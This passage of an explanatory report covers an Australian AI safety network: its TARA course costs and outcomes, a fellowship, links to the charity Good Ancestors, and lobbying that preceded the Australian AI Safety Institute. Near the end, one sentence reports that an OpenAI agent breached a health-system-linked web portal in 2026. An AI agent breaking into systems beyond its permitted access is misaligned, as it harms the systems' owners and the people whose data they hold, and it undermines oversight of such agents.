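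Some graduates also had help from other programmes. Jack Payne, a co-founder of Lyptus Research, completed another technical course, ARBOx, and joined the SPAR research programme. Broeren also won a place at SPAR in 2025, and then became TARA's technical programme manager. A fairer test of TARA's effect would compare the 21 participants with the applicants who narrowly missed a place, although 25 rejected applicants would make a small comparison group.

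### What a place cost

The first course cost AU$18,880, against a budget of AU$22,856. The organisers saved money by getting both venues free, one from the Sydney Knowledge Hub and the other from the company Bellroy in Melbourne. The cost per person depends on whom one counts:

- Dividing AU$18,880 by the 21 people who started gives AU$899 each.
- Dividing it by the 19 who finished gives about AU$994 each.
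- One more participant would have added only about AU$382, until the group needed a second teaching assistant.

The last figure implies that about AU$10,900 of the total was fixed. With 26 participants, the number the organisers planned per teaching assistant in 2026, the average would have fallen to about AU$800.

These figures leave out most of the organisers' work. Volunteers did much of it, and the Long-Term Future Fund was paying Kyriacos's salary. After a reader praised the course's results for its budget, the organisers added a note that the cost per participant "would otherwise be much higher". They thought this round was more than 20 times cheaper than in-person fellowships, and that the format was still five to 15 times cheaper. They gave no figure when asked what the course would have cost with paid staff.

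As a rough estimate, paying one organiser to work half-time for six months, at the AU$150,000 a year that Kyriacos proposed for his own job, would add AU$37,500. The cost per participant would then be about AU$2,700, three times the published figure. That would still be cheap compared with a programme that houses people overseas, but TARA also provides less, since 11 hours a week for 14 weeks comes to about four weeks of full-time study.

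### Could the course speed up AI, or empty the region?

Kidd warned in his donor's note on Kyriacos's proposal that graduates might go to work on making AI more capable, because learning to find flaws in AI models also teaches much of what is needed to build better ones. His answer was to choose applicants for their values as well as their technical skill.

The organisers did little in 2025 to check either. They relied mainly on written applications, and suggested interviews and coding tests as better ways to assess ability and commitment. A better reply is that TARA gives an ambitious engineer few skills useful only for building stronger AI. Participants already needed strong programming skills, and more than half of the taught weeks covered interpretability and evaluations. Reinforcement learning weakens this reply a little, because AI companies use it heavily to improve their models. The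 follow-up figures do not settle the matter, because the organisers have not said what the six traced graduates without a safety role or fellowship were doing.

Emigration is a problem only for some of the network's aims. In his note on *Bridge Funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)*, Kidd noted that Australians can get British and American work visas fairly easily, so they could take AI safety jobs in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. He listed this among the main points in favour of the grant. If the aim is to lower the risk from AI worldwide, a graduate who moves to a leading research group may do more good there than at home.

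But Kyriacos also hoped that a future government institute would hire people like TARA's graduates, and each departure makes that harder. The three researchers he cited as proof of Australian talent, Jan Leike, Buck Shlegeris and Ramana Kumar, had all made their careers overseas. TARA may lose fewer people than a residential course would, because it recruits people who find it hard to move. Some fellowships that its graduates enter could still draw them abroad. The organisers have not published where the 2025 group now lives.

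### From two cities to the wider region

In September 2025, Gardner-Challis and Castaing were still looking for money to run TARA again. They thought the format could eventually train more than 1,000 people a year. The next round, from 7 March to 13 June 2026, was much larger than the first. By late February the organisers had accepted about 75 people across Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Singapore, Manila and Tokyo, and had nine places left. They planned to have three or four teaching assistants, each teaching groups in two cities by video.

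Applications for a second 2026 round closed on 26 July. The organisers hoped to add Taipei, Hong Kong, Bangalore, Delhi, Hyderabad and Auckland to the original six cities, depending on where they found enough strong applicants. Auckland would be the first New Zealand site. In early August the organisers were still recruiting teachers, at AU$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. Each teacher would earn about AU$14,560 over 14 weeks, more than three quarters of the cost of the whole first course.

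The same advertisement gave participants' likelihood of recommending TARA as 90 per cent and the share very or extremely satisfied with its management as 95 per cent. Both figures are slightly lower than in 2025, so they probably include the first 2026 round. A small drop would be unsurprising in a course that had roughly quadrupled in size. The advertisement gave no completion rate for the new group, which would better show whether the format works outside Australia.

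TARA no longer appears to be an AISANZ programme. Kyriacos still directs it but has left AISANZ's leadership, and TARA has its own website and advisers, including Kidd, Gardner-Challis and Wilhelm. AISANZ deserves credit for starting the course and for the 2025 round, but not for the 2026 rounds, which are the work of the people who now run TARA.

### The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship

Leong and Payne organised the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, a separate project, for the summer of 2026. Kerrison was to lead a Melbourne group if there were enough good applicants. The fellowship lasted ten weeks, seven of them partly in person, and offered mentors, discussions and desks but no pay. Its organisers mainly wanted to help fellows work out where they could contribute most, and treated getting them a job as secondary.

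Leong first ran the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship in early 2022 with James Dao. In *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship Review*, he wrote that late funding and the Omicron wave of Covid had disrupted the programme, and that he spent the first few weeks in isolation. He accepted everyone who applied. Only one fellow had a research project, while the others thought about their careers or upcoming doctorates. Leong expected most of the benefit to come from two people who had been interested in AI safety but had not yet acted on that interest.

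Three of the five fellows from that year now work in AI safety, according to the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship website. A fourth co-founded an existential risk organisation but has since moved on. The second fellowship was online and was probably the early 2023 summer programme, which Leong also led. He thought it was much less effective than the first, although several of its participants now work in the field too. According to the website, these outcomes are "certainly not counterfactual impact", and AI safety jobs have since become much harder to get.

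## How is AISANZ connected to Australian policy advocacy?

AISANZ has done little lobbying of its own. It is connected to Australian policy mainly through Good Ancestors, a charity that researches and promotes government policy on catastrophic risks such as pandemics and advanced AI.

Greg Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors, spent 15 years in the Australian public service, where his work included counter-terrorism, cyber security and the response to Covid. His staff include Luke Freeman, who used to run Giving What We Can, and Emily Grundy, a former AI governance researcher at MIT. Good Ancestors said in a funding appeal that AI safety made up about 80 per cent of its work. It looks for a moment when a policy could change, then adapts existing research into a proposal for Australia. Its staff take the proposal to ministers and their advisers, which they call the "inside game",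 and build support among churches, unions and the media, which they call the "outside game". They say that the government has used their briefs in internal decisions, but that they cannot make all their evidence public.

A community network like AISANZ can succeed even if no law changes. It can also include people who disagree about what governments should do, whereas a charity that lobbies ministers, such as Good Ancestors, has to ask for something specific. But the two are useful to each other, because Good Ancestors needs people to write submissions and sign letters, and AISANZ knows how to reach them.

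### The 2023 consultation

Kyriacos says that he and Leong ran two "grassroots advocacy campaigns" with Good Ancestors during the part-time years, but he doesn't say what they were about. One was probably the response to "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia", a discussion paper that the federal industry department published in June 2023.

Good Ancestors thought the government was neglecting catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic gains. Its *Safe and Responsible AI* reports that the organisation's submission asked the government to acknowledge those risks, join international agreements, fund safety research and set up an Australian laboratory to assess AI models. Good Ancestors also held workshops in several cities and online to help other people write submissions. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023) reports that about 50 people had attended by late July. About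 three quarters of them thought they were likely to make a submission, and about 70 per cent said they would have been unlikely to do so without the workshop. They may have overstated its effect because they had just attended it.

Alexander Saeri, one of the contacts for that effort, later wrote that the Australian AI safety community had arranged more than 70 submissions. The department received more than 500 in all, according to Copyright Agency's *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023), so the community's share was at most about one in seven. Saeri does not mention AISANZ, but there is other evidence that people from the network took part:

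- In an email he later sent to politicians, Kyriacos wrote that he had worked with Good Ancestors on a submission to the consultation.
- AI Safety Melbourne, which Leong listed as one of the network's local groups, prepared notes on every question in the discussion paper. The writer of *Submission to government* (2023) used them and thanked the organisers.
- Good Ancestors had help from unnamed "AI Safety community organisers".

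AISANZ therefore very probably had a part in the 70-plus submissions, but nobody has said how many came through it. The submissions also didn't necessarily ask for the same things. The Melbourne submission went further than Good Ancestors, proposing permits for advanced AI systems and a limit on the computing power used to train them.

Saeri hoped that this work had helped persuade Australia to sign the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks, in November 2023. He recalled that a senior government adviser had recently compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a Mars colony. The remark shows how sceptical some officials were, but 27 other countries also signed, so Australia might well have done so without a local campaign.

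### Later consultations and AISANZ's own submissions

After going full-time in May 2024, Kyriacos advertised Good Ancestors' online sessions on AI regulation. He said this produced "peak attendance" of 23 at one session and 21 at another, though some attendees would presumably have come anyway. The sessions may have concerned the government's 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails (legal requirements for high-risk AI). If so, Effective Altruism Sydney was also finding participants. Its *Help Shape Australia's AI Laws* advertised a workshop with Sadler on 30 September, four days before submissions closed.

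Kyriacos also wrote that AISANZ had "submitted formal recommendations to government AI safety inquiries", but he did not name the inquiries or describe the recommendations. The obvious candidate is the Senate's 2024 inquiry into adopting AI, but none of the 245 numbered submissions in Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* is under the network's name. Kyriacos made a submission as an individual, as did Michael Kerrison (now the network's director), Jack Payne, Nelson Gardner-Challis and Hunter Jay. Kyriacos may have been counting his personal submission as the network's, or AISANZ may have written to another inquiry, so it is unclear what AISANZ itself recommended.

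In its *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, Good Ancestors asked the Senate for an institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, promote research on their safety and work with similar bodies abroad. The charity also wanted suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, to make it harder to build a biological weapon.

In 2026 AISANZ again brought Good Ancestors together with people who might write to Parliament. Sadler and Grundy were two of the five announced speakers on its online panel about Parliament's AI inquiry. The others came from the Uniting Church, Gradient Institute and Global Shield, a charity where Sadler is also a board member or adviser. The Sydney AI Safety Space offered to help people at its screening start a submission.

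Good Ancestors is also the fiscal sponsor of the Sydney AI Safety Space, which budgets for a sponsorship fee. Good Ancestors has a status that makes it easier for American foundations to give to a foreign charity. The arrangement is administrative and does not commit the office's users to Good Ancestors' policies. It links Good Ancestors to AISANZ only indirectly, because AISANZ no longer runs the office.

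### Twenty-one emails to politicians

Kyriacos also sent 21 emails to politicians himself and got four meetings. He concluded that Australian politicians "might be more accessible than in other countries". His email introduced him as a local resident who organised people concerned about AI, and it urged the government to set up a national AI safety body.

Kyriacos got four meetings from 21 emails, a success rate of 19 per cent. With a sample this small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 40 per cent, even if the 21 politicians were typical. They may not have been, since his standard email said he lived "just down the road" from the recipient's electorate. In an earlier count, he had two meetings from seven emails. If those seven are among the 21, the next 14 produced only two more, although chance could easily explain the drop.

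Kyriacos ran the trial only in Australia, so it cannot show that the country is unusually open. In the United States, a researcher who had been working with the Center for AI Safety also used unsolicited emails to get 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. The comparison is loose because staff are easier to meet than elected members, but such emails clearly work outside Australia too.

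The results of the meetings are less clear. Kyriacos said that the assistant defence minister had agreed to write to the minister responsible for AI and ask for an AI safety institute. He did not report whether the letter was sent or answered. Still, one email led to a meeting with a member of the government, which gives other people in the network a reason to try.

### Does AISANZ want to pause AI?

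Kyriacos made a more radical case in the same email, warning that companies would not voluntarily stop developing more powerful AI, so a government would have to impose a pause. He directed readers to AISANZ and PauseAI, an international campaign to halt development of the most advanced systems. On his personal forum profile, he calls for a global moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is worldwide agreement to build it.

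These are his own views. His 2025 funding appeal for AISANZ does not mention a moratorium, and the open letter he signed as its director that year asked for much less. But a politician who read the email could easily have thought the network supported a pause, because the email presented AISANZ's work and PauseAI's together.

In March 2026, AISANZ and a group called Responsible AI Development hosted a careers event at which PauseAI Australia presented its position. PauseAI (2026) lists the talk among its activities, alongside street stalls, letters to politicians and a petition that collected 168 signatures. By then Kyriacos was no longer AISANZ's director. Inviting a campaign to speak does not imply endorsing it, and people considering a career in AI safety have good reason to hear from those who think research alone will not be enough.

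### The open letter before the 2025 election

Australians for AI Safety is a campaign rather than a membership network. It began in July 2023 with a letter asking Ed Husic, then the industry minister, to take the dangers of AI seriously. Kyriacos also signed the letter. Good Ancestors gave the campaign support and expertise, and Sadler was its spokesman.

On 24 March 2025, ahead of the federal election, the campaign published a new open letter. It called on the next government to create an AI safety institute to provide technical expertise, and to pass an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk systems. The campaign also published a scorecard of where parties and candidates stood.

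The letter's main argument was about trust. It said Australians were hesitant to use AI because the country lacked the kind of safety system that makes people willing to fly. Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) quotes Kyriacos, as director of AISANZ, making the same argument: "Robust assurance justifies trust." This is the clearest public position taken in the network's name, but it doesn't show whether members were consulted or agreed.

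The two demands faced different political obstacles. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* warned that an AI Act could become part of a trade dispute with the US. An industry association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon had already complained to the US government about Australia's proposed rules. An institute that tested models and gave advice would carry less of this risk.

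### An institute, but not an AI Act

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, said it would test and monitor AI models and advise on gaps in regulation. He declined to give a budget that day. The figure usually quoted is A$29.9 million, but *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) gives A$29.4 million over four years.

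Even the higher figure is only about A$7.5 million a year. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, compares this with about A$11 million a year in Singapore and A$50 million over five years in Canada. In late 2025, Good Ancestors surveyed 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that more than half said funding below $10 million a year would stop them taking a job at the Institute. The Institute's budget is below that threshold, though some respondents might still accept a real offer.

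Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, leads the Institute. In July 2026 Paul Salmon, a professor who had signed the open letter, joined as head of safety science research. The Institute was already testing frontier models by then, according to a speech by Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology. In *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton also described projects on whether people can supervise very capable AI and on what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. The Institute has agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts, and its *About us* page mentions others with leading AI companies.

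It is not a regulator, so it cannot make those companies comply with anything. Charlton said that existing regulators would deal with AI under existing laws, which the government would strengthen where necessary. This rejected the open letter's call for an AI-specific act. Hunter Jay of the Sydney AI Safety Space also criticised the government's April 2026 reply to the Senate inquiry. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* (2026), Jay accused the government of ignoring physical dangers from AI and moving far too slowly, but hoped that the Institute would improve matters.

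Events have since put pressure on that policy. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the health system, and the public did not learn of it until September. A cross-party committee set up by Parliament in August then advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report in November made more than 40 recommendations. One is to create a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. A regulator with legal powers would meet much of the campaign's second demand, but the government does not have to accept the committee's advice.

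Charlton gave his speech at the Australian AI Safety Forum, which people sometimes confuse with AISANZ because of its name. The forum is separate from AISANZ, which does not organise it, although members of the network attend. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* (2026) advertised a two-day meeting at the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 July for researchers, officials and businesses, with sponsorship from the industry department.

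### How much credit can the advocates claim?

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Australia committed to creating an AI safety institute. The ministers, Ayres and Charlton, both attributed the Institute to this commitment in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025). The open letter came ten months after the summit and asked the government to keep the commitment, so the letter cannot have been the source of the idea.

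The campaign may still have affected whether and when the government acted. Australia was the only signatory without an institute in March 2025, according to the campaign, and took another eight months to announce one. A promise neglected for that long can easily lapse, especially if few voters know about it.

Good Ancestors has the best-documented claim to influence. After Sadler gave evidence to the Senate inquiry in August 2024 alongside Harmony Intelligence, independent Senator David Pocock asked the two organisations for written advice on how to fund and structure an institute. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024) then recommended one and cited Sadler's evidence. However, neither major party took a position at the time, and one of them eventually set up the Institute.

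Other groups also wanted an institute, including the Business Council of Australia and Electronic Frontiers Australia. The engineering academy ATSE (2025) welcomed the announcement, saying the government had taken up ATSE's recommendation. But ATSE's report calling for an institute had come out only the week before, and Ayres said work had been going on for months, so the report is unlikely to have prompted the decision. PauseAI Australia marked the Institute as achieved on its list of three main policy goals.

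Australia might well have created an institute without Good Ancestors, since the idea had so many supporters and the government had already made a promise to other governments. The charity more plausibly sped up the institute's creation or influenced its design. AISANZ contributed even less than the charity. Its director signed the letter, lobbied a few politicians and helped fill Good Ancestors' workshops. Salmon's appointment adds little evidence of influence, because a government looking for a safety scientist had good reason to hire him whether or not he had signed a letter.
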